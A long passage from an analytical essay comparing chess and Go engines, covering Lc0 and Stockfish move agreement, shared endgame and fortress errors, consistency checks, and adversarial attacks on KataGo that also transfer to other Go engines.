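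The August figures also need caution. Laskos listed newer versions of Ethereal and Komodo than in May, yet their match rates with other ordinary engines are identical to the May results to two decimal places. He probably reused the old data, in which case the fast Stockfish had 0.1 seconds per position, not the one second he stated. He acknowledged he had not been careful with some of the ordinary engines. The results for Stockfish at 30 seconds appear to be new.

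Even with 30 seconds, Stockfish matched the Lc0 networks much less often than they matched each other. In the August test, late networks from separate runs chose the same move 73% to 78% of the time, roughly 15 to 20 points more often than Stockfish matched any of them. A difference in strength alone would explain that gap only if Stockfish was still much further from best play than Lc0.

### Openings and unfamiliar positions

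*Policy determining quiet early opening preferences of Leela* (Laskos, September 2020) compared an Lc0 network with Stockfish 11 and 12. Laskos used positions three moves into grandmaster games, then opening positions from Chess960, the variant with a shuffled back rank. The engines had half a second per move.

| Pair | Standard openings | Chess960 openings |
|---|---|---|
| Lc0 and Stockfish 12 | 63.9% | 43.1% |
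| Lc0 and Stockfish 11 | 52.8% | 45.3% |
| Stockfish 11 and Stockfish 12 | 52.8% | 39.4% |
| Lc0 with search and its policy alone | 80.4% | 47.0% |

In standard openings, Stockfish 12 matched Lc0's moves more often than those of the previous version of Stockfish. Version 12 was the first to use a neural network by default, and it came out before Stockfish began training on Lc0's data. Replacing the handcrafted evaluation with a network therefore seems to have brought Stockfish closer to Lc0 without direct copying.

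That closeness disappeared in Chess960, where Stockfish 12 agreed with Lc0 slightly less often than Stockfish 11 did. All the match rates fell, possibly because these positions offer more reasonable moves. But the rate between Lc0 and Stockfish 12 fell the most, by 21 points, compared with 13 between the two versions of Stockfish and 7 between Lc0 and Stockfish 11.

The last row of the table suggests one reason. In standard openings, Lc0's search still chose its policy's first move 77% of the time after five seconds. In Chess960, which Laskos says the network had not trained on, the search chose a different move more than half the time. Lc0 had trained on the standard openings so much that its policy worked rather like an opening book. Match rates from well-known openings may therefore be a poor guide to how often two engines would agree in other positions.

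### AlphaZero's choices in the Ruy Lopez

The four AlphaZero runs did not all favor the same reply to the Ruy Lopez, although they used the same code, search and training method and differed only in their random starting points. The table shows the probability each run's policy gave to three replies after a million training steps.

| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
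| Nf6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bc5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

If each network picked its reply at random according to its policy, runs 2 and 3 would choose the same move about 83% of the time, and runs 1 and 4 about 77%. Any other pair would match only 7% to 11% of the time. McGrath and colleagues don't find the split surprising, because there is little theoretical difference between the two main replies.

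AlphaZero's training could easily turn a small difference into a strong preference. The policy learns to predict which moves the search visits, and the search then visits those moves more. If Nf6 and a6 are nearly equally good, a slight early advantage for one of them could grow until the policy almost ignores the other. So the probabilities of around 90% don't mean that either network had found one move to be much better.

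The runs were more alike in which moves they considered reasonable at all. At the start of training, AlphaZero spread its probability almost evenly over White's 20 possible first moves. Three runs ended with an entropy of 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits, where

entropy = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m)

and p(m) is the probability of move m. This is as much spread as an even choice among about seven or eight moves. Similar entropies don't prove that the runs favoured the same moves, but McGrath and colleagues also report striking similarities in how the policies developed.

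The Ruy Lopez is a single position, chosen because it illustrates a difference, so it doesn't contradict the high match rates between Lc0 runs. It does show that networks trained the same way can still choose different moves. When two networks agree on 75% of moves, some of their disagreements on the rest could be as strong and as unimportant as this one.

### Later engines

Similarity tests have not kept up with new engines. FireFather's *sim03* tested engines up to Stockfish 15, released in 2022, on 2,000 positions. Most neighbouring versions of Stockfish chose the same move in about 60% to 64% of positions. Lc0's closest match was Fat Fritz, another network running inside the Lc0 program, at only 55.7%. This supports the view that a shared program and search are not enough to produce the 71% to 75% agreement that Laskos found between Lc0 runs.

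The same result implies that Lc0's agreement with Stockfish 15 was below 55.7%, although Stockfish had by then been learning from Lc0's data for about a year. Training on another engine's evaluations apparently doesn't lead to the same moves when the network and the search are so different. This conclusion is tentative because FireFather used the test's default settings and doesn't state the hardware, so Lc0 may have had little time to search.

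In March 2021, forum member gaard tested how often engines chose the same move in 3,600 positions, at one second each, and posted the results in jjoshua2's thread *Simex including NNUE* (2021). Stockfish 13's closest match was Fat Fritz 2, as expected, since Stockfish's developers had described that engine as a near-copy of Stockfish. (Fat Fritz 2 is unrelated to the Lc0 network called Fat Fritz.) Stockfish 13 matched Sjeng, a much older engine, on only 37% of moves.

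A newer test by the hobby site SCCT (2023) found that many leading engines were close relatives of Stockfish, while the more original Arasan 23.4 averaged about 42% agreement with the others. Engines' moves became more similar when they had more time and processor threads. No published test appears to cover Stockfish 17 or later, so it is unclear whether training on ever larger amounts of Lc0 data has brought Stockfish's moves closer to Lc0's.

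### Do engines share a style?

Engines could differ on many individual moves and still play the same kind of game. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (Cerioli, Lee and Servedio, 2025) looked for broader patterns of play in 1,200 grandmaster games and 1,200 tournament games between Stockfish and Lc0.

The researchers define tension by drawing a network for each position, whose nodes are the pieces and the empty squares they contest. A link means that one piece attacks another, defends it, or controls an empty square that an enemy piece could move to. The researchers record the links in a matrix, where an entry is 0 if two nodes aren't linked, 2 if they are pieces that attack or defend each other, and 1 for any other link. Tension is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ₁. If every link counts as 1, two linked pieces on their own give a tension of 1, and three pieces all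 linked to each other give 2. λ₁ lies between the average and the largest total of link values per node, so it is high when many pieces are heavily interlinked.

In both engine and grandmaster games, tension rose during the opening, peaked between about moves 15 and 30, and then fell, more slowly in the engine games. Engines captured on only 13% of their moves, compared with 20% for grandmasters, so more pieces stayed on the board. The peak was higher in the human games according to the main text, but lower according to one appendix.

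High tension alone doesn't indicate good play. Cerioli and colleagues found higher tension in simulated games of random legal moves than in games by engines or grandmasters, because random players rarely resolve a threat sensibly. But among human players, total tension over a game rose steadily with rating, and Stockfish's total tended to rise when it searched more deeply in games against itself. Some of the difference between engines and grandmasters may therefore come from strength, and the researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate stronger play from distinctively artificial play.

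The study offers little evidence that Stockfish and Lc0 have the same style, because they played each other in every tournament game. The tension in a position depends on both players. Lc0 might build it up while Stockfish only declines to release it, or the other way round, and the average tension would be the same. Cerioli and colleagues also ran games between copies of Stockfish, but not between copies of Lc0, so they had no profile of Lc0's own play to compare with Stockfish's.

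The engines also didn't always choose their openings. According to the paper, Lc0 could select openings from a database only from 2023 onward, and the engine games, unlike the human ones, became unbalanced from the first few moves. At least the early part of the tension curve may therefore reflect the tournament's starting positions.

### Best play or a shared recipe?

Laskos favored the explanation that the engines were approaching best play. He suggested that this would fit his results if only one move preserved the game's outcome in 75% to 80% of the test positions, and if Lc0 found the right move in 90% to 95% of positions given one second and Stockfish in 75% to 80% given 30 seconds.

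These assumptions roughly reproduce the match rates, but they are hard to believe. They imply that Stockfish, searching for 30 seconds, gave up a win or a draw in 20% to 25% of these mostly quiet positions. A chess game contains dozens of moves, so an engine that erred this often would rarely hold a draw against a strong opponent. Yet even Stockfish 8, with its older evaluation, drew 72 of its 100 games against AlphaZero. Laskos himself was uneasy about the first assumption, because positions in endgame tablebases don't usually have so few good moves.

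More likely, many of the test positions have several moves that preserve the result, and the Lc0 networks tend to rank those moves in the same order. In a reply to Laskos, the programmer Bojun Guo explained how this could happen. Two moves in a drawn position may have the same value under perfect play but give the opponent different chances to go wrong. Lc0's networks learn from the results of imperfect games and from the choices of a particular search, so they learn to prefer one of the two. Separate runs with the same training method would tend to learn the same preference.

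Such a preference is not necessarily arbitrary. If one drawing move is harder to answer than another, any engine that learns from games between fallible players might learn to prefer it, whatever the engine's design. This could partly explain why Stockfish 12's choices moved closer to Lc0's in standard openings before Stockfish had used any of Lc0's data. But which mistakes are likely depends on who is playing, and Lc0 learned mainly from games against itself.

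Both explanations probably contribute. Late Lc0 networks from different runs agreed with each other on about 75% of moves, while extra time raised Stockfish's agreement with them from about 50% to 59%. Greater strength closed roughly a third of the gap between these two agreement rates. Much of the rest probably comes from what the Lc0 runs shared, including their training method, type of network and search. This division is approximate because Stockfish might have agreed more often with hours per move, and one person produced nearly all the data.

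A better test would use an engine that learned from its own games, with a different search and none of Lc0's data. *SimpleChess 3.1.0* describes a candidate. Its network is of the same general type as Stockfish's, but it trained first on the engine's own handcrafted evaluation and later on its self-play games, never on evaluations from Stockfish or Lc0. Researchers could train it twice from scratch and compare both versions with Lc0 in unfamiliar positions, giving each enough time to play at a similar strength. Best play would be the better explanation if the two versions agreed with Lc0 as often as with each other, whereas much more frequent agreement between the two versions would point to their shared recipe.

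## Do chess engines make the same mistakes?

Strong engines often agree on a move simply because it is good. This can't explain a shared error, so shared errors are a better test of convergence than shared moves, provided that we know which moves are errors and how often two engines would err together by chance.

### Measuring shared errors

Suppose that engines A and B each choose a move in N positions whose correct results we know. Let aᵢ be 1 if A's move in position i throws away a win or a draw, and 0 if it doesn't, and define bᵢ in the same way for B. Then

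joint error rate = (1/N) Σ aᵢbᵢ

If engine A errs in 4% of positions and engine B in 5%, and their errors are independent, both should err in 4% × 5% = 0.2% of positions, or about 2 in 1,000. If they both erred in 20 of 1,000 positions, the joint error rate would be 2%, ten times the rate expected by chance.

Even a tenfold excess wouldn't prove that the engines share a flaw, because some positions are harder than others. Suppose that 900 of the positions are so easy that neither engine errs, and that in the other 100, A errs 40% of the time and B 50%. The totals are still 40 and 50, but the engines would both err in about 20 positions even if their errors in the hard positions were independent. A fair test has to compare positions of similar difficulty. It also helps to check whether the engines choose the same wrong move.

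No published study appears to report how often two independently developed chess engines both err in the same position. The available studies give each engine's error rate separately, which puts only loose limits on the overlap.

### Endgames with known results

Haque (2021), in the thesis *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Lc0's moves with endgame tablebases, which cover positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Haque counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only delayed a win. Haque tested only positions in which the choice of move could change the result.

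| Visits per move | Errors with three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 0.009% | 0.231% | 1.857% |
| 400 | 0% | 0.003% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0% | 0.001% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0% | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

The five-piece figures come from a sample of positions in one endgame, queen and rook against queen, where a win can take 66 moves, so they may overstate the effect of adding a piece. In this endgame, the policy erred in 5.2% of drawn positions and 1.1% of won ones. Of the six four-piece endgames, it erred more often in won positions in three and more often in drawn positions in the other three.

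The only overlap in the thesis is between Lc0 with and without search. When the search chose a wrong move, the policy usually had too. In a paper also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) describe some exceptions. In one pawn ending, the policy ranks a winning pawn move first, but the value output is slightly higher for a king move that only draws. With up to 1,600 visits, the search follows the value output and plays the king move. It needs about 2,700 visits to settle on the pawn move.

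Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested both engines on 17 endgames, using Stockfish 15.1 and Lc0 0.29, the current versions in early 2023. Added up by number of pieces, their counts give these error rates without search:

| Pieces | Correct result | Stockfish | Lc0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Win | 0.05% | 0.49% |
| Three | Draw | 0% | 0% |
| Four | Win | 1.57% | 0.93% |
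| Four | Draw | 1.36% | 0.81% |
| Five | Win | 1.40% | 1.66% |
| Five | Draw | 2.61% | 1.86% |

Sadmine and colleagues conclude that wins are easier for Stockfish and draws are easier for Lc0. They base this on totals that combine endgames with different numbers of pieces, and the four-piece endgames supply most of the draws but fewer than half of the wins. Both engines did slightly better on draws than on wins with four pieces, and worse on draws than on wins with five. This could be a sign of similar weaknesses, or it could just reflect which endgames the researchers chose.

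Stockfish made about 282,000 mistakes and Lc0 about 228,000 in 18.4 million positions. Based on these counts, the engines could have shared anywhere from zero to about 188,000 mistakes. Multiplying their overall error rates predicts about 3,500 shared mistakes by chance. Calculating separately for the wins and draws of each endgame raises the prediction to about 5,600, because both engines were weak in some of the same endgames, such as bishop and knight against pawn. Difficulty therefore matters here too, and a count of shared mistakes would have to be well above 5,600 to suggest a common flaw.

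The researchers must have had the data for such a count, because for another calculation they separated the four-piece positions where only Lc0 erred from those where only Stockfish did. The two engines' errors were therefore not identical, but the researchers don't report how many positions were in either group, or how many both engines got wrong.

The comparison may also be unfair to Stockfish. It has no policy output, so its figures presumably come from the smallest search the program allows. The researchers set both engines to an Elo of 2850, and Stockfish lowers its strength by adding noise to its move selection. If that limit was active, the noise caused some of Stockfish's mistakes.

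The researchers also had both engines search 400 positions per move on four sets of positions from three of the endgames. Both made far fewer mistakes, and Lc0 still made fewer than Stockfish. But 400 positions is a very small search for Stockfish. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found that Stockfish 15.1 needed about 81,000 positions per move to play as well as Lc0 did with 400.

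These results are for older versions of the engines. Stockfish has had several major releases since version 15.1, and Lc0's transformers have beaten it in major tournaments, according to Monroe and colleagues. No tablebase comparison of the newer versions appears to exist.

### Errors that show up as contradictions

Tablebases cover only positions with a few pieces, but contradictions between an engine's evaluations can reveal errors in positions with any number of pieces. For example, if a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it. If the two evaluations differ, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

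Fluri and colleagues ran four such checks on Lc0 and then on Stockfish 15.1. They used the same data for both engines, with search settings that made them equally strong. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1.

| Change to the position | Lc0 | Stockfish 15.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 0.09% | 1.8% |
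| Play the engine's recommended move | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Play the only legal move | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Swap the two sides' positions | less than 0.01% | 0.9% |

Both engines failed every check, sometimes badly. In one position from a master-level game, Lc0 gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. Once Black had played it, Lc0 put the chance at 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

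The difference between the columns is less informative. Stockfish's converted scores reach −1 and +1 more easily than Lc0's, which inflates its failures. Lc0's near-perfect result in the last row is probably due to its input format. Its network receives each board from the point of view of the player to move, so a position and its colour-swapped version are almost identical inputs.

Fluri and colleagues did not count how often both engines failed on the same position, but they published their data and code, so someone still could. They also used a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to make Lc0's evaluations more inconsistent. It found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling, so random positions may miss many of the flaws that a trained opponent could find.

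### Plaskett's puzzle and the two kinds of search

Plaskett's puzzle is a composed endgame that the English grandmaster Jim Plaskett showed to players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987. Only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White seems to be losing but can force checkmate in 15 moves, starting with a knight check. On the third move, White has to give another check that lets Black capture the knight.

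*Chess AI* (2021) tested Stockfish 14 and Lc0 on a corrected version of the puzzle. Stockfish found the checkmate after examining nearly 1.9 billion positions in 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. Lc0 examined 60 million positions and did not find it. In a major tournament at the time, Stockfish examined about 1,084 positions for every one that Lc0 did. By that standard, Lc0 had 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish in this test.

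Both engines made the same mistake at first. After 77 seconds on the original version of the puzzle, Stockfish still evaluated the position as losing for White, and the winning move was not among its top five. It chose to promote a pawn instead, as Lc0 did in the corrected version. Further search corrected the error in only one of the engines.

Stockfish sorts the moves in each position by how promising they look and searches the later ones less deeply. Sacrifices tend to come late in this order, so Stockfish is slow to find the ones that work. But it repeats its search at increasing depths, and eventually it searches even the later moves deeply enough.

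Lc0's policy assigned a probability of 7.4% to the winning check and 15.8% to a knight capture. Lc0 also evaluated the positions after the check as bad until its search reached the checkmate, so it spent 92.5% of its search on the capture and only 7.4% on the check. When the researchers played the first move for it, Lc0 found the checkmate after searching 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed around 500 million from the same point.

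The two kinds of search therefore tend to have different blind spots. Alpha-beta search misses ideas beyond its current depth, and MCTS misses moves that its network considers unlikely or bad. More time usually helps both, but MCTS can spend most of it on the wrong move. This evidence comes from a single puzzle with 2021 engines, so it shows how the errors can arise but not how often they do.

### Fortresses

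A fortress is a position that the stronger side can't break, despite a large material advantage. ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* describes one in which White, already far behind in material, gives up a bishop. White then advances one pawn after another with check until the pawns lock the whole board. Black can't get through, so the game is a draw.

Different engines could share the flaw of misjudging fortresses, which are drawn positions where the side with extra pieces can't make progress. An evaluation that gives weight to extra pieces will favour the stronger side, and search does little to correct this because it can keep finding harmless moves that preserve that side's advantage. The search may detect the draw only when it reaches the 50-move rule, which allows a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. This problem affects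 both alpha-beta search and MCTS.

In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues tested several engines on 53 fortresses and similar locked positions. Some were versions of a puzzle by the physicist Roger Penrose, in which Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against White's four pawns. All three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. They counted a position as solved if the engine's evaluation after searching was close to the correct result. The table compares these positions with 200 general puzzles that computer-chess enthusiasts had collected because they were hard for engines.

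| Engine and search | General puzzles | Fortresses and similar positions |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 15, 2 minutes | 79.6% | 42.3% |
| AlphaZero, 1 million simulations | 32.4% | 40.9% |
| Stockfish 15, 20 minutes | 87.6% | 56.6% |
| AlphaZero, 100 million simulations | 66.0% | 45.3% |

With the shorter searches, Stockfish was far better than AlphaZero at the general puzzles but hardly better at the fortresses. A hundred times more search doubled AlphaZero's score on the general puzzles but barely changed its score on the fortresses. Fortresses were therefore hard for both engines in a way that other difficult positions were not.

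The rates don't show whether the engines failed on the same fortresses. With the shorter searches, Stockfish failed on 57.7% of the positions and AlphaZero on 59.1%. These add up to 116.8%, so both engines must have failed on at least 16.8% of the positions, and could have failed on as many as 57.7%. If their errors were independent, both would have failed on about 34%. With the longer searches, the engines could have failed on entirely different positions.

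Zahavy and colleagues also showed that AlphaZero's weakness came largely from its training data. A smaller version of AlphaZero solved only 3.6% of the positions, but it solved 96.2% after they trained it with half of its self-play games starting from the test puzzles, without giving it the solutions. When they held back a random third of the positions from training, it solved 88.2% of those, but many were variations of positions it had trained on. When they held back the original Penrose puzzle and all its variations, it solved only 11.8% of them. It had apparently learned particular fortresses instead of the general idea. Separate self-play runs might share this weakness because fortresses rarely come up in their games.

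By 2024, Lc0 seemed to handle at least some fortresses better than Stockfish. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a tournament game in which Lc0 drew a lost position against Stockfish by building a fortress. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated its position at +7, although +3 corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%. The score took more than 100 moves to fall below +3. Without any search, the researchers' largest Lc0-type transformer gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and put the chance of a draw at 76.3%. Monroe and Chalmers developed these networks and chose the example, so it shows only that the two engines' blind spots were not identical.

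According to the Stockfish team, version 18 evaluates fortresses "significantly better" than earlier versions. The team credits improvements to the search, including a "correction history" that adjusts evaluations using patterns found during the search. This should help with fortresses because the evaluation keeps making the same error in similar positions. However, the announcement gives no solving rates, and there appears to be no newer test of both engines on the same fortresses. If Stockfish and Lc0 now agree on more of them, Lc0's data could be part of the reason, since Stockfish 18's network also learned from it.

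### Positions unlike the training data

A network that learns by imitating an engine might also copy the engine's mistakes. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tests how far such imitation extends, using a transformer with 270 million parameters trained to predict Stockfish 16's best moves. This transformer has the same design as the DeepMind network whose concepts were harder to read in Chess960, but is a separate model.

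The researchers removed every training position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the transformer on such positions and on others far from its training data. They recorded how often its move was legal and how often it matched Stockfish 17's first choice.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches with Stockfish 17 |
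|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Invented positions with up to 4 rooks and 15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

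The transformer kept following the rules long after it stopped choosing Stockfish's moves. Some of the disagreement is harmless, because a Chess960 starting position has many good moves, whereas each puzzle has only one. In those starting positions, the transformer's move was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time. In the positions with many rooks and knights, the figure was only 13.8%, though White has so much material there that many other moves may also win.

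Complete games measure quality more clearly. The researchers entered the transformer in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It finished third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. In Horde, a variant where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last against weakened versions of a related engine. Its play got worse as the games became less familiar, while Stockfish could still search for good moves in Chess960. The transformer therefore makes its own errors outside its training data.

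The transformer is far from superhuman, with a Lichess rating of about 1550 in standard chess, so a stronger one might stay closer to Stockfish. The results also can't show whether it inherited Stockfish's mistakes, because Mészáros and colleagues treat Stockfish's choice as the correct answer, and a copied mistake would count as a success. Tablebase positions would avoid this problem, because their correct results don't depend on an engine's evaluation.

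## Does an attack on one Go engine work on others?

Go allows a more direct test of shared flaws than chess, because in 2022 researchers found a reliable way to beat KataGo and could then try it on engines from other projects. If an attack developed against one engine works on another without further training (zero-shot transfer), the two engines probably share the flaw it exploits.

### Capture, liberties and life

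Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of the same colour on neighbouring points form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A single stone in the middle of the board has four. When a player fills the last liberty of an opponent's group, they remove the whole group from the board.

Most rule sets forbid a move that leaves the player's own stones without liberties, unless it captures something. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is alive because the opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it and can't legally fill either one first. A group is dead if it can't make two eyes, connect to a living group or capture the stones around it. Players often leave their opponent's dead stones on the board, since they can capture them whenever they need to.

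A cyclic group forms a closed ring around some enemy stones. It can have many liberties, inside and outside the ring, and still have no eyes. Once the opponent surrounds it from the outside, the ring has to break out or capture enemy stones before its liberties run out.

### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, one whose network no longer changed. They adapted the AlphaZero recipe:

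1. The new program starts from random parameters and plays against KataGo instead of against itself.
2. It chooses moves with MCTS, using 600 visits. Whenever its search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, it takes a move from KataGo's own policy output. This requires running KataGo's network on any position, but not seeing its parameters.
3. It learns only from its own moves, so that it doesn't learn to imitate KataGo.
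4. Once it wins often enough, it faces a stronger KataGo. The researchers began with an early network that didn't search, moved on to later networks, and then raised the number of visits in steps to 131,072.

Training the final version of the attack would have taken a single standard graphics chip about 2,223 days. Training KataGo's network would have taken the same chip at least 15,881 days, so the attack needed just under 14% of KataGo's training compute. An earlier version that used 7.6% of KataGo's training compute won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human.

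The trained opponent is a poor Go player. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS and ranked around 17 kyu, which is novice level. Wang, a novice, beat it in both of their games. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats top professionals. The trained opponent must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo, because it is too weak to win through general skill.

### The passing attack

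The first strategy from this training depended on how Go games end. When both players pass in succession, the game is over and the score decides the winner. The trained opponent secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, placed a few stones inside KataGo's area and passed. KataGo then passed too and lost.

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) explains how this happened. Two humans would agree that the stray stones were dead and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules used in these games, an algorithm removes a player's stones only if they can't survive even when the other player never defends. An empty area then counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones, so a few stray stones cancelled most of KataGo's territory. After its last move before the pass that lost the game, KataGo predicted on average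 that it would win by about 134 points, but passing made it lose by about 86.

Some Go players doubted that this was a real exploit, since KataGo would have won under human scoring. The researchers replied that KataGo had trained on these rules more than on almost any others, that its network received the rules as an input, and that they had turned off its options for human-like passing. KataGo did make a mistake under the rules it was playing by, but the mistake was about when to end the game, so it is little evidence of whether KataGo can judge a fight between groups of stones.

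The attack was also easy to stop. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but only about 15% when KataGo had 8 visits, and none at 32 or more. Even when the trained opponent simulated KataGo's search accurately, it won 8% of games at 16 visits. A hand-written rule that kept KataGo from passing too early defeated the attack in all 1,000 test games. The researchers don't report trying the attack on other engines, so these results provide no evidence that the engines share a flaw.

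### From a ring of stones to a capture

After giving KataGo the rule about passing, the researchers repeated the training, which this time produced the cyclic attack. In one game that shows how the attack works, the trained opponent plays White against KataGo at 1,600 visits.

1. White opens badly. Before move 10, KataGo puts its own winning chances above 90%.
2. At move 20, White starts a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead. White's other moves stay near the edge, which leaves the centre to KataGo.
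3. From move 74, White uses the apparently dead stones to help surround KataGo's stones in the top left. This takes more than 100 moves. Meanwhile, KataGo's stones around the square group join up into a ring.
4. KataGo could still save the ring with a simple move and win by a huge margin. The team's Go expert thought that even someone who had played for a few months might find it. KataGo plays elsewhere.
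5. White's move 189 closes the last way out. The ring can no longer escape or make two eyes, so White can capture it. The game continues for another 109 moves, but KataGo has no chance of recovering.

KataGo's value output typically stays above 99% for most of a game like this. It often collapses only one move before White captures the ring.

More search helps KataGo but does not stop the attack. When KataGo used 10 million visits (positions searched) per move, the trained opponent still won 72% of games. In the games KataGo lost at this setting, its last chance to save the ring came about eight moves before the capture on average, compared with about six in games where it searched less. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits for the decisive move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

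The rule about passing was not responsible for these losses, because the cyclic attack worked just as well after the researchers removed it.

### The same opponent against other engines

The researchers then played the trained opponent, unchanged, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Its search still used KataGo's network to predict the other side's moves, so its predictions were often wrong. The table gives the opponent's results against all three engines.

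| Engine | Positions examined per move | Games | Trained opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |
| Leela Zero | Up to 40,000 | 132 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 142 | 3.5% |

The last two rates come from only eight wins against Leela Zero and five against ELF OpenGo. The true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 12% for Leela Zero and from 1.5% to 8% for ELF OpenGo, so the results don't show that either engine resists the attack better than the other. The amount of search can't explain why KataGo did worse than both engines, because KataGo lost most of its games even with far more search.

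The few wins are still significant, because the trained opponent plays at a novice level and should never win a game at these settings. Under the Elo formula, a 3.5% score corresponds to a gap of about 580 points. A human rated 580 points below the world's top player would still be among the best 250 or so in the world, and both engines were playing at a level the top player couldn't match.

The wins were also very large. *Transfer*, a page of games on the project's website, shows two wins against Leela Zero by 354.5 and 367.5 points. These are the largest margins possible for Black and White respectively, because the board has 361 points and White gets 6.5 extra for moving second. The trained opponent controlled the entire board at the end of both games. In the losses on the same page, it was behind by only 20 to 55 points.

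### What happens when a person uses the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the trained opponent's games and learned to use the attack without a computer's help. According to *Human games*, another page of the project's website, he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each examined 100,000 positions per move. He also won six of nine games against Leela Zero when it examined 4,096 positions per move.

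Pelrine's game against Leela Zero at 100,000 visits followed the same course as the attacks on KataGo. By move 61 he had placed the stones that would become the centre of the ring. At move 95 he gave up a safe connection to surround the ring, and he had it surrounded by move 156. Leela Zero could still have survived by capturing one of the surrounding groups, but it did not detect the danger and resigned at move 199.

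The result that made the news was Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games, reported in Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. He played these games against JBXKata005, then the strongest program available on KGS, and captured the ring even in the game he lost. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat anyone. But JBXKata005 is a customised KataGo, so these games show how reliably a human can use the attack, but not whether it works on other engines. The six wins in nine games against Leela Zero are much better evidence of a shared flaw.

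Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the Chinese engine FineArt. *Vision transformer* also lists Golaxy, another Chinese engine, as vulnerable. The evidence for this seems to be a video in which Golaxy, KataGo and FineArt all misjudge prepared positions containing rings.

Prepared positions are in some ways the most direct test, because nobody has to lure the engine into building a ring first. David Wu, KataGo's creator, tried this before anyone had trained an attack. Posting as "lightvector" in RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he recalls testing, in 2020 or 2021, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thinks, MiniGo, another open copy of DeepMind's method. He says all of them misjudged rings in the same way. The test was informal and he gives no figures, but his recollection agrees with the later games.

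| Engine | Trained opponent's best result | Humans have won with the attack | Misjudges rings in prepared positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| Leela Zero | 6.1% | Yes | Yes |
| ELF OpenGo | 3.5% | Yes | Yes |
| FineArt | No test | Yes | Yes |
| Sai | No test | Yes | No report |
| Golaxy | No test | No report | Yes |
| MiniGo | No test | No report | Probably |

### One engine's fault or a shared weakness?

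When the results came out, some readers took the low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo to mean that the attack exploited a flaw specific to one program. The researchers replied that the trained opponent had won its games against those two engines by capturing rings, and that Pelrine had beaten Leela Zero the same way. At least one critic then withdrew the objection.

If the engines share the weakness, the trained opponent may have won so rarely because it had memorised KataGo's habits, as an experienced Go player suggested in the discussion. The ring takes well over 100 moves to build, and for most of them the engine is so far ahead that many different moves would win. KataGo tends to choose certain ones, and the trained opponent had learned a way of building the ring that those moves don't disturb. Another engine may choose different moves and spoil the ring by accident.

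Suppose that the attack depends on 27 of the engine's moves, and that each time a new engine has a 90% chance of making a move that lets the attack continue. The attack will then succeed in 0.9²⁷, or about 6%, of games. These numbers are invented, but they show that an engine could misjudge rings exactly as badly as KataGo and still lose only one game in 17.

The attack's poor transfer within the KataGo project fits this explanation. After further training against a newer KataGo network, the attacking program won 47% of games against that network but less than 13% against another recent one, which had a different design but had learned from the same self-play games. Its win rate against the original network fell from 97.3% to 55.8%. If transfer is this weak between networks with the same training data, a 6% win rate against an unrelated engine is not evidence that the engine is sound.

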